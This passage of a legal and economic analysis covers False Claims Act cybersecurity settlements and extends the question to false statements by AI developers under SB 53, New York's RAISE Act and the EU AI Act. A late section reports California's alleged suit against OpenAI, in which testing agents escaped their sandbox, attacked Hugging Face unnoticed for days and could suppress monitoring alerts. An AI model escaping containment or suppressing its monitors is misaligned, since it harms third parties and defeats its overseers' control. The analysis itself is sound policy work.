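| Oct. 2024 | ASRC Federal Data Solutions, $306,722 | Left Medicare patients' data unencrypted | No | Yes |
| Oct. 2024 | Penn State, $1,250,000 | Misstated when it would reach full compliance | Yes | None reported |
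| Feb. 2025 | Health Net and Centene, $11,253,400 | Certified compliance despite missed scans and unrepaired flaws | No | None reported |
| Mar. 2025 | MORSECORP, $4,600,000 | Left a score of 104 uncorrected | Yes | None reported |
| May 2025 | Raytheon and Nightwing, $8,400,000 | Used a noncompliant internal system on 29 contracts and subcontracts | Yes | None reported |
| July 2025 | Hill ASC, $14,750,000 | Billed for cybersecurity services it had not qualified to sell, among other charges | None reported | None reported |
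| July 2025 | Illumina, $9,800,000 | Claimed that insecure software met security standards | Yes | None reported |
| July 2025 | Aero Turbine and Gallant, $1,750,000 | Lacked required controls and shared protected files with a foreign company | No, self-disclosed | Unauthorized access |
| Sept. 2025 | Georgia Tech's research corporation, $875,000 | Posted a score for a campus that did not exist | Yes | None reported |
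| Dec. 2025 | Swiss Automation, $421,234 | Failed to protect drawings of military parts | Yes | None reported |
| June 2026 | LOGZONE, $507,144 | Billed the Navy while far out of compliance | No | None reported |
| Sept. 2026 | Honeywell Aerospace, $2,042,518 | Billed for work done on a noncompliant network | Yes | Alleged by the relator, but not in the settlement |
| Nov. 2026 | ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, $13,000,000 | Stored data in an unsuitable cloud and lacked security plans | Yes | None reported |
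| Nov. 2026 | Johnson Controls, $5,000,000 | Failed to control access to protected information | Yes | Ransomware attack in 2023, link to the case unclear |

Relators began 13 of these cases, which together brought in about $69.3 million, or 68 percent of the settlement money. Most of the rest came from Hill ASC and Health Net, which the government pursued without a relator, so LOGZONE's small payment understates how much the government finds on its own.

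Only six of the settlements involved a breach or other exposure of data, whether proven or alleged. The case against Health Net, which ran a military health insurance program, did not. According to whistleblower.law's *$11.25 Million FCA Settlement Underscores Cybersecurity Compliance is a DOJ Priority*, the government alleged that the company missed its own deadlines for scanning its networks and fixing flaws, and ignored warnings from outside and internal auditors. Arnold & Porter (2025) describes these as failures to do "day-to-day" compliance work. Health Net denied the allegations.

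### Fifteen or sixteen, and whether $13 million is a record

Published counts of the settlements differ, mostly because of Aerojet and Hill ASC. Akin and Mayer Brown both counted 15 settlements by early 2026, while the table has 16 by then. The one they left out is probably Aerojet, whose relator sued six years before the initiative began. Arnold & Porter (2023) called Verizon's 2023 settlement the third cybersecurity settlement, which is correct only if Aerojet is excluded. Including Aerojet gives 16 settlements worth more than $80 million, which matches what Hogan Lovells reported. Later settlements with LOGZONE, Honeywell, ILC and Johnson Controls bring the total to 20.

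The Justice Department's figure for fiscal year 2025, more than $52 million from nine settlements, matches the table. The nine settlements listed from ASRC Federal to Georgia Tech total just under $53 million. The match depends on including Hill ASC's $14.75 million, since the other eight total $38.2 million.

That matters for the claim that ILC Dover's $13 million settlement was a record. Hill ASC had paid more only 16 months earlier. The relator's lawyers, Whistleblower Law Collaborative, called ILC Dover's settlement a record in the headline of their press release, *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million* (2026). Smoak (2026), in *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*, calls it the largest reported cybersecurity settlement of the past two years. Starks more cautiously called it one of the bigger ones.

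The lawyers could defend their claim by leaving out Hill ASC, an information technology company that allegedly sold agencies specialized cybersecurity services without having passed the required technical evaluation. According to Inside Government Contracts (2025), Hill's $14.75 million settlement covered several kinds of billing, so an unknown part of it had nothing to do with security. Hill is also missing from whistleblower.law's list of 2025 cases. ILC's payment therefore seems to be the largest for failing to protect a company's own systems, but it is not the largest in the Justice Department's count.

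The yearly totals rose from about $4.4 million in fiscal 2023 to $14.0 million in 2024 and $53.0 million in 2025, then fell to about $3.0 million in 2026, when the table shows three settlements. Early in fiscal 2027, ILC and Johnson Controls agreed within a few weeks to pay $18 million. With so few cases, a year's total depends mostly on when two or three large ones happen to settle, so neither the rise nor the fall is good evidence of how hard the department is working. Even in fiscal 2025, the highest year, cybersecurity settlements made up less than 1 percent of the $6.8 billion recovered under the Act.

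### What a company gains by confessing

The department promised "very hefty fines" when it announced the initiative, as Arnold & Porter recalled in 2023. By then, the first two settlements had been for under $1 million and under $300,000. The median payment has since risen, but the department rarely seems to collect the triple damages that the Act allows. According to Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026), it usually settles for about double the government's loss, as it did with LOGZONE.

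A company that reports its own violations can pay a lower multiple of the government's loss. The best example is Aero Turbine, which maintains military aircraft and belongs to the private equity firm Gallant Capital Partners. Aero Turbine allegedly lacked required controls between 2018 and 2020. HaystackID, an electronic evidence company, reports in *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* that Aero Turbine also allegedly shared protected files with a software company in Egypt for two months in 2019. The government alleged that a Gallant employee was involved. Aero Turbine sent the government two written disclosures and fixed the problems, and both companies identified the people responsible. Mintz estimates that they paid about 1.5 times the loss instead of double.

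At 1.5 times the loss, a payment of $1.75 million implies a loss of about $1.17 million. At double the loss, the companies would have paid $2.33 million, so disclosing apparently saved them about $580,000. But a company that says nothing pays only if it is caught. If money were the only consideration, disclosing would be worthwhile only for a company that thought its chance of being caught was above 75 percent ($1.75 million ÷ $2.33 million).

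Few companies can think the risk is that high unless an employee has already threatened to sue, so the credit may mostly attract companies that expect trouble anyway. Companies also have other reasons to disclose. Procurement rules require many contractors to report credible evidence of False Claims Act violations, and let agencies bar contractors from government work if they knowingly fail to do so. Verizon also disclosed its own problem, but the department did not say how much credit it gave. Akin writes that the department has applied its credit policies more keenly in cybersecurity than anywhere else, so publishing the multiple in each case would be an easy improvement and would help companies decide whether to come forward.

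### The arithmetic of a false score

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, a penalty deters someone who cares only about money if the chance of being caught times the penalty exceeds the gain. If the government's loss equals what the contractor gained, double damages deter only contractors that expect to be caught more than half the time. Triple damages lower that threshold to a third.

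A rough calculation suggests how far the actual chance falls short. It compares a small company, which pays about what Swiss Automation or LOGZONE paid if it is caught, with a larger one that pays the median of the 20 settlements, about $3.4 million. It makes these assumptions:

- A false score saves the company the first-year cost of fixing its gaps, which Fuentes and colleagues put at $148,200 for a small business and $543,400 for a larger one.
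- Legal fees bring the total cost of being caught to $700,000 for the small company and $4 million for the larger one.
- About 80,000 contractors hold controlled unclassified information, which is roughly the Defense Department's estimate in its 2024 CMMC rule.
- One in five of them, or 16,000, has materially overstated its compliance.
- Fourteen of them settled in about five years. Akin counts nine settlements over Defense Department requirements among the first 15, and Aerojet and the four latest cases make 14.

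The chance that an overstating contractor paid a settlement in those five years was then 14 ÷ 16,000, or about 1 in 1,140.

| | Small contractor | Larger contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by a false score | $148,200 | $543,400 |
| Cost if caught | $700,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Chance of being caught needed to deter | 21% | 14% |
| Estimated chance over five years | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Expected cost | about $610 | about $3,500 |

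On these assumptions, the small contractor saves about 240 times what it should expect to pay. The one-in-five figure is a guess, but the saving would exceed the expected cost even if the true figure were much lower. If only one contractor in 50 had overstated its compliance, the small company's expected cost would be about $6,100. Even if sealed suits tripled the number of settlements, that cost would rise to about $18,400, an eighth of the saving. Fourteen settlements would deter small contractors only if no more than about 66 companies in the defense industry had overstated their compliance.

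The real deterrent is stronger than this calculation suggests. A company caught lying may also lose contracts or, in an extreme case, its right to bid. If that cost the small contractor another $2 million in profit, a 5.5 percent chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. Executives may fear criminal charges, which their company cannot pay to settle. They may also overestimate the risk, since law firms send them an alert about every settlement. And many people who run defense companies would not lie to the government even if it were profitable.

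The risk also varies greatly between companies. A contractor that has just fired a security director who kept records of ignored warnings could easily face a risk above 21 percent. A 12-person machine shop whose owner fills in the score alone may face almost none. The Act may therefore give companies a fairly good reason to listen to their security staff, but a much weaker reason to be honest if they have no such staff. Steptoe notes that the Administrative False Claims Act lets agencies pursue cases that the Justice Department declines. This could eventually raise the risk for small suppliers, but only if someone notices the false scores.

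Settlements also deter less because they come late and the company usually pays, even when the people who misstated its compliance have left. Health Net, for example, paid in 2025 for conduct that ended in 2018. Sometimes the business has been sold by then. Nightwing bought Raytheon's cybersecurity business in 2024, nearly three years after the alleged violations ended, and still had to join the settlement as a successor. This liability gives buyers a good reason to inspect a contractor's security before a purchase, but it does little to deter a manager who plans to sell.

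Large contractors may also regard the payments as minor. Hogan Lovells points out that Raytheon settled for $8.4 million when its relator had alleged more than $30 billion in government contracts, and that MORSECORP settled for $4.6 million when its relator had alleged more than $100 million. Those comparisons exaggerate the leniency, since much of the contract money presumably paid for work that no security failure affected. It would be better to compare each settlement with what the company saved by not complying, but nobody has published that figure for Raytheon.

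### Honest low scores and the new minimum

The calculation assumes that a contractor must either fix its network or lie about it, but for years a company could also truthfully post a score of 40 and still be eligible for the contract. Billing under that contract carried some legal risk, though less than lying did. A false score therefore gained the company less than the calculation assumes, so a smaller penalty should have been enough to deter lying.

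Since November 2025, CMMC has set a minimum score of 88, so a contractor that honestly reports a 40 loses any contract that requires Level 2. Contractors therefore have more to gain from a false score than they did before the program. That would have been reasonable if outside assessors had arrived a year later as planned, but the July 2026 suspension removed the assessors and kept the minimum. The main new deterrent for contractors that assess themselves is now the annual affirmation by a named official.

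### How accurate the self-assessments are

There is plenty of evidence that contractors fail to meet the security requirements, but little about how many misreport their compliance. In 2019, the Defense Department's inspector general examined a small, nonrandom group of contractors and found that they did not consistently implement the required controls, with weaknesses that included missing multifactor authentication, weak passwords and unpatched known vulnerabilities. A special report in 2023 found similar problems across several years of audits and cyber-fraud investigations. The 2019 audit came before most contractors had to post scores, so the auditors could not compare a company's network with its score. The 2023 report drew partly on cases of suspected fraud, and contractors in those cases would look worse than average.

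Government assessors have better evidence, but little of it is public. The Defense Contract Management Agency has presented lists of the requirements that contractors most often fail, with federally validated encryption and multifactor authentication near the top. These are worth up to 5 points each, so a company that wrongly counts both as met can overstate its score by 10. The agency does not seem to have published each assessed company's own score alongside the assessors' score, which would be the most useful evidence. LOGZONE's scores of 110 and −170 are public only because the company settled a fraud case.

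Surveys are easier to find than other evidence, but less reliable. In 2022, CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defense contractors, commissioned Merrill Research to survey 300 contractors. About 87 percent reported scores below 70. In the 2024 edition, only 4 percent of respondents considered themselves fully ready for CMMC certification. CyberSheath profits when contractors worry about their scores, and companies that answer the survey may differ from those that ignore it.

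Many contractors volunteered bad scores in the 2022 survey, which if anything suggests that they are fairly honest about poor security, at least when anonymous. Commentators often cite such results as evidence that self-attestation has failed, but this one would be evidence of lying only if the same companies had posted higher scores with the Defense Department, which the survey did not measure. The department could settle much of this question by assessing a few hundred contractors and publishing the average gap between their assessed and posted scores. It would have to choose the contractors at random, rather than by suspicion or the importance of their contracts.

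### Whether fraud suits change behavior

The best evidence that False Claims Act suits deter fraud comes from Medicare. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023), the economist Jetson Leder-Luis studied four groups of successful whistleblower cases about overbilling. For each group, he used spending on similar care that the suits did not affect to estimate what Medicare would have spent on the disputed care without the suits, then compared that estimate with actual spending. The settlements recovered about $1.9 billion. He estimated that lower spending afterward saved about $18.9 billion, roughly ten times as much.

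That is a large effect, so settlement totals alone can badly understate what the Act achieves. A suit against a few hospitals can change how hundreds of others bill. If cybersecurity suits had a similar effect, $102 million in settlements might matter a great deal.

But there are good reasons to doubt that this result applies to cybersecurity. Leder-Luis chose successful cases about large sums, so weaker suits probably deterred less. Hospitals also know that investigators can search their bills for a practice that led to a settlement elsewhere. A machine shop that reads about MORSECORP has less reason to worry, because it knows that nobody can search its network that way. Stopping a suspicious kind of bill also costs far less than rebuilding a computer system, so the same threat could change contractors' behavior much less.

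The effect in cybersecurity would also be hard to measure. Medicare spending falls when overbilling stops, but contractors' average posted score could move either way after a settlement. It would fall if the settlement scared contractors into reporting honestly, rise if it scared them into fixing their networks, and might not change if it did some of both. The Defense Department could instead look for contractors that sharply cut their own scores in the months after a settlement, since they would have little reason to do so except to correct an error. Such a study would need only the department's own database, but no one seems to have published one.

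The Medicare evidence suggests that settlements could deter false attestations, but the small number of cybersecurity cases casts doubt on this, and neither is conclusive. The arithmetic applies only to executives who deliberately weigh the risks and benefits, which many never do, and Leder-Luis studied an industry where the government already holds most of the evidence.

### The argument over outside certification

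The Defense Department did not think the existing threat of liability was enough. When it introduced CMMC in a 2020 rule, it explained that clause 252.204-7012 gave it no way to verify a contractor's security before awarding a contract. It cited the inspector general's 2019 findings and the cost of stolen information, including a White House estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. The department used private assessors because it could not expand its own staff fast enough to visit so many companies.

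The timing argument is stronger than the one based on that estimate, which covers the whole economy and does not show how much certification would save. Even if the False Claims Act were perfectly enforced, a fraud suit might recover money years after a foreign government had copied the drawings for a missile part, but it could not get the drawings back.

Contractors object that the rules, especially those on marking and scope, are so unclear that honest mistakes can look like fraud. Akin correctly answers that "mistakes are not actionable" under the Act. But a company can spend a lot on lawyers before it proves that it made an honest mistake, and the threat of triple damages may persuade an innocent company to settle. Error is hardest to distinguish from fraud in cases of implied certification, where the company made no explicit false statement.

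Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the worst cases in the table. No reasonable reading of NIST SP 800-171 could raise a score of −170 to 110, and Health Net's auditors had allegedly told it what was wrong. The objection is much stronger for a company like Swiss Automation, a parts subcontractor that may have had little contact with the Defense Department. Nothing public shows that it misunderstood its duties, though. The settlements cannot show how often honest companies pay, because none of them includes a finding about what the company knew.

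If honest companies do pay settlements, the Act is a weaker deterrent as well as less fair, because telling the truth does less to reduce a contractor's risk. Suppose a company that lies has a 3 percent chance of paying a settlement, and one that makes an honest mistake has a 2 percent chance. Lying then adds only 1 percentage point of risk, and some careful companies may decide to avoid defense work. Clearer rules about scope and marking would therefore make the Act a better deterrent even if the Justice Department brought no additional cases. Outside certification would also help, because a company and its assessor would have to argue over ambiguous requirements before the company billed the government.

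## California's false-statement rule and the False Claims Act's reach over AI developers

A defense contractor posts its assessment score to win federal contracts, so a false score usually leads to a false claim. AI developers publish most of their evaluation results for the general public, and most of their customers are companies and individuals. The False Claims Act therefore covers only some of what they report about their models. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws against false statements by AI developers, and these laws apply even if no government buys the model.

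### When a false evaluation result becomes a false claim

Suppose a developer tests how often people can trick its model into writing malicious software. The attempts succeed 30 percent of the time, but the developer reports 3 percent in its bid for a federal contract. The agency signs the contract and pays the invoices. This looks much like the fraud that Markus alleged at Aerojet. Emails among the testers would probably prove knowledge. If the agency had asked bidders for the success rate, materiality would be fairly easy to prove too.

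If the developer instead puts the 3 percent in a report on its website and sells the model only to private customers, the Act does not apply, because nobody has asked for federal money and so there is no claim. If the lie led federal officials to decide that the model needs no regulation, the harm would be serious, but the Act still would not apply, because it protects the government's money.

The outcome is less clear if an agency buys the model six months after the report appears. The false number does not have to be in the bid or on an invoice, but the plaintiff has to show that it could have influenced the purchase. That would be easy if the contracting officer had put the report in the contract file. It would be much harder if the agency wanted a model to summarize letters from the public and the false number was about biological weapons.

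Many evaluation results also concern models that developers don't sell. They test experimental versions for months before a release and keep some for internal use. If a developer lies about how securely it contains an experimental model, a relator will struggle to connect that lie to an invoice for a different model.

A developer that sells through another company could still be liable if it gave false test results to a contractor that then built the model into a product for the Army.

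The amount a developer might owe for the same false result depends heavily on the contract price. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Triple damages on a $1 sale are at most $3, and a single invoice adds a penalty of at most $28,619. In July 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements with four AI developers worth up to $200 million each. If false results had led the department to overpay by 10 percent on one of them, the loss would have been up to $20 million, or $60 million when tripled.

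### What federal contracts ask developers to state

Defense contractors report their cybersecurity under a standard contract clause, with a set scoring method and a database. There seems to be no comparable general procurement rule requiring AI developers to post their models' evaluation results and have an executive affirm them.

The nearest thing is guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Its April 2025 memo on federal use of AI, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them. A December 2025 memo on buying large language models, M-26-04, tells agencies to obtain certain documents from vendors, including model or system cards, in which developers usually summarize their tests. Agencies can also ask for more detail, such as the results of political bias tests.

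These memos bind agencies, and a vendor makes no promise merely because its customer has rules to follow. The federal policies that Adams cited against Dell and Glenn cited against Cisco had the same weakness. But once an agency has demanded a system card and the developer has supplied one, a relator can point to a specific document that the government received as part of a sale, which is better evidence than Adams had.

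A relator would still need to find a definite claim in the card. A reported 3 percent failure rate on a named test would qualify, but a phrase like "extensive safety testing" is almost as hard to prove false as Illumina's claims about unnamed standards.

Some of the largest deals are also hard for outsiders to examine. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Defense Department was an "other transaction," which is exempt from most procurement rules, so the two sides negotiate terms that standard clauses would otherwise supply. The False Claims Act still applies, but outsiders may not know what the developer promised about testing, so a relator would probably need to have seen the agreement.

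Claims about what a model can do raise similar problems. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) covers an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, into whether the company misled the commands about its ability to predict global events.

Whether such a statement could be fraudulent depends on its form. "Our system will warn you of the next coup" is a forecast, so like Penn State's completion dates, it is false only if the company did not believe it. "Our system predicted 80 percent of last year's coups" is a checkable claim about the past. Even that number means little without the number of false alarms, since a system that predicts a coup everywhere will predict every coup that happens. A company that reported the 80 percent and hid the false alarms would be telling the kind of misleading half-truth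 that the Supreme Court described in *Escobar*.

Materiality might be the company's best defense in such a case. If a command renews its contract after using the forecasting software for a year, it has seen how well the software forecasts, and the company can argue that the sales pitch no longer mattered. A buyer cannot judge a model's safeguards this way, because it may not see them fail until someone attacks them.

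### SB 53's ban on false statements

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and applies whether or not a developer has made a sale. It covers "frontier developers," defined as those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

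A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law therefore now requires developers to report some evaluation results, much as the Defense Department requires contractors to report a cybersecurity score.

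The law bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer would generally not violate this ban by inflating its model's scores on coding, medical accuracy or child safety, or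 by lying about a model, even a dangerous one, trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Within those limits, the ban is easier to enforce than the False Claims Act. The attorney general does not have to find an invoice, and the ban does not mention knowledge. It instead exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were also reasonable under the circumstances.

Suppose a team tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but a software bug makes the model refuse every question. The team sincerely reports that the model gave no dangerous help. Under *SuperValu*, that sincere belief would be a strong defense to a False Claims Act suit unless someone had ignored a warning. SB 53's second condition would also require the developer to have been reasonable, and a court could ask why nobody noticed that the model had refused the harmless questions too.

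The good-faith exception covers only statements. A large developer that breaks its own framework commits a separate violation, and that part of the law contains no good-faith defense. This distinction could have mattered in the first public accusation under SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, but it disputed the accusation, arguing that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

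Contractors also complain that the Defense Department's rules are ambiguous, but they have a stronger case than OpenAI, which wrote its own framework. If ambiguity is a good defense, developers have a reason to write vaguely. It is also hard for a company to misreport its compliance with a framework that commits it to very little.

SB 53's penalties are small for large developers, the only companies that face them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. The total could be higher if each false statement counts as a separate violation, which the text leaves open. SB 53 also prohibits smaller frontier developers from lying about catastrophic risk, but it sets no penalty for doing so.

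Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

### Whistleblowers without a reward

SB 53 protects "covered employees," whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company if they have reasonable cause to believe it happened. An evaluator who reports that a developer published a false test result therefore doesn't have to prove that the lie endangered anyone.

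If the developer fires that evaluator, the evaluator has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the evaluator anyway. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues and award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the response to their complaints.

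These rules would have suited Markus and Tenney. But "covered employee" doesn't include a salesperson who notices that a customer presentation contradicts the test results, and who therefore has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also excludes someone at an outside testing firm, who is not the developer's employee.

The informant also gets no share of the penalty. Even a False Claims Act share of 15 to 30 percent would come to only $150,000 to $300,000 of the $1 million maximum, before the lawyer's cut, and many researchers at leading AI companies earn more than that in a year. A higher cap would do more than a reward alone to attract lawyers who work for a percentage.

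An employee whose company sold the model to a federal agency could file a qui tam suit instead. California and New York have their own false claims acts that reward relators, so a sale to either state might also allow such a suit.

### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's SB 53. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The state attorney general will then be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for false statements. The higher penalty for repeat violations improves on California's flat cap, but it is still small for a leading developer.

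The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a Commission request. The maximum is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026.

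Negligence is enough, so the Commission has less to prove about a company's state of mind than the Justice Department does. But this provision covers only what a developer tells the Commission. A false claim in a blog post would not trigger it unless the developer repeated the claim when answering an official request. A separate provision sets a lower maximum fine, €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover for most companies, for misleading national authorities or the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems. EU rules protect whistleblowers who report violations of the AI Act but do not pay them.

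### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its public statements about testing its models. The case follows a July cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents carried out roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's summary of the court papers, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

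The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes several assurances as misleading. OpenAI allegedly told the public that it:

- ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight
- monitored its models robustly
- tested them in secure environments, or sandboxes, strong enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage

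The state alleges that OpenAI knew the test environment was flawed and, in the weeks before the attack, "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Headwaters Wire reports that OpenAI also allegedly lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it manages severe risks.

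The assurance of "constant oversight" is easier to disprove than "robust" or "secure", which are matters of degree, as "adequate" was in the Illumina case. If nobody was watching for days, the assurance was false, though the state will have to show that OpenAI's actual words amounted to a promise of constant oversight.

The number of incidents is also in dispute. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap proves deception only if OpenAI stated or implied that the 27 were a complete list. The two figures may also be based on different definitions of losing control.

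All of this, including the assurances at the center of the case, concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, not whether it inflated a model's scores. But the assurances still affect how far anyone can trust the scores, because a developer that doesn't know what its agents are doing during a test may not know what the test measured.

The complaint's caption cites two California laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and so lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other laws. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies would fit SB 53's rule on frameworks.

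The state had good reasons to lead with the older law. It covers deceptive statements of every kind, so the attorney general does not have to show that a statement concerned a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. California courts ask whether a business practice is likely to deceive the public, so the state does not have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or that any particular person relied on it. The difference between "ignored" and "missed" could decide a False Claims Act case, but it matters much less under the older law.

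The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state has sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. One defendant would need at least 400 violations to owe $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The state may not find it difficult to prove that many, since courts can count each deceptive communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a related one on false advertising, over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The state also wants restitution and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations.

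Public nuisance does not require a false statement, so this claim could continue even if OpenAI had described its sandbox accurately. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer, and asks the court to order the company to end the danger.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state says OpenAI obstructed its investigation.

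The first part of that answer resembles Aerojet's argument that other contractors were not compliant either. It could help against the nuisance claim, where a court may consider whether OpenAI acted reasonably, but it does little to show that OpenAI's own assurances were true. The point about publishing reports is stronger, because the complaint uses OpenAI's disclosures against it. Boone notes that these include a disclosure that OpenAI's agents could suppress monitoring alerts. A developer watching this case may conclude that it is safer not to write such things down, as a contractor might after reading about MORSECORP.

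Private groups can also use the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before the state sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, and they cannot collect civil penalties. Of the laws in the table below, only the False Claims Act pays informants.

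| Law | Who may bring a case | What they must prove | Maximum penalty | Reward for informants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Justice Department or a relator | A knowing falsehood, material to a claim for federal money | Triple the government's loss, plus $14,308 to $28,619 per claim | Usually 15 to 30 percent of the recovery |
| SB 53 | California attorney general | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the developer's framework, outside the good-faith exception | $1 million per violation, large developers only | None |
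| California Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general, some local prosecutors, or private parties that lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, in public cases only, plus restitution | None |
| California public nuisance law | Mainly public prosecutors | Substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | No fixed penalty; a court can order the defendant to end the nuisance | None |
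| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York attorney general | A violation such as a false statement by a large developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission, which imposes the fine itself | Intentional or negligent supply of incorrect, incomplete or misleading information on request | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

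## Whether fraud liability can replace advance checks of AI evaluation results

Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School set out the standard economic comparison between making companies pay for harm afterward and checking what they do beforehand in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that the choice depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, how likely a lawsuit is, and what each system costs to run. Shavell was writing about accidents rather than lies, but his factors also apply to AI developers' reports if we treat careful testing and honest reporting as the precaution and a misleading evaluation result as the danger.

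### Shavell's four factors

Shavell put the argument in mathematical form in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends *x* on precautions, and an accident that does harm *h* then occurs with probability *p(x)*. The best *x* for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*. But the company has assets of only *y* and expects to be sued over an accident with probability *q*, so it minimizes *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of *h* and *y*.

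Suppose a model could do $50 billion of harm, its developer has $20 billion, and the chance of a lawsuit is one-half. If the harm occurs, the developer can expect to pay 0.5 × $20 billion = $10 billion on average, so it has reason to take only as much care as a $10 billion harm would justify.

Fraud laws usually cap a company's liability far below its assets. The maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53, California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, is $1 million. With the same one-half chance of paying, a developer would expect to pay only $500,000 for a false report about a $50 billion danger. Shavell worried about companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause. A leading AI developer probably could not pay for the catastrophe that its lie concealed, but it could easily pay the penalty for lying.

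The usual remedy for companies that cannot pay is compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that risk-based premiums make a company pay for expected losses in advance. This could help with accidents but would help less with fraud, because insurers generally do not cover deliberate lies, and an insurer that sets premiums partly from the developer's own test results needs those results to be true.

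Information is the factor that most favors liability. A developer knows its models, how it tested them and which results it discarded. In Shavell's model, a regulator that cannot see each company's risk has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for safe companies and too lax for dangerous ones. But he also considered regulators who know things that companies do not, and this partly applies to AI. A government laboratory that tests several developers' models can compare them, and officials may have classified information about weapons.

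An AI developer seems much more likely to be sued than a defense contractor. About 1 in 1,140 contractors with overstated scores settled over five years, according to the earlier estimate. There are only a few leading AI developers, and journalists, watchdog groups and state attorneys general watch them closely. But outsiders cannot rerun a test whose questions are secret or test a model that the developer uses only internally, so many false results would come to light only if an employee reported them.

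The last factor is cost. Shavell (2012) showed that the ordinary negligence rule has a built-in cost advantage over regulation, because courts examine a company's conduct only after harm occurs, while regulators also have to examine companies that never harm anyone. Fraud suits similarly require a tip or some other sign of a problem. This saves a lot when there are about 80,000 contractors to assess, but very little when there are only a few AI developers.

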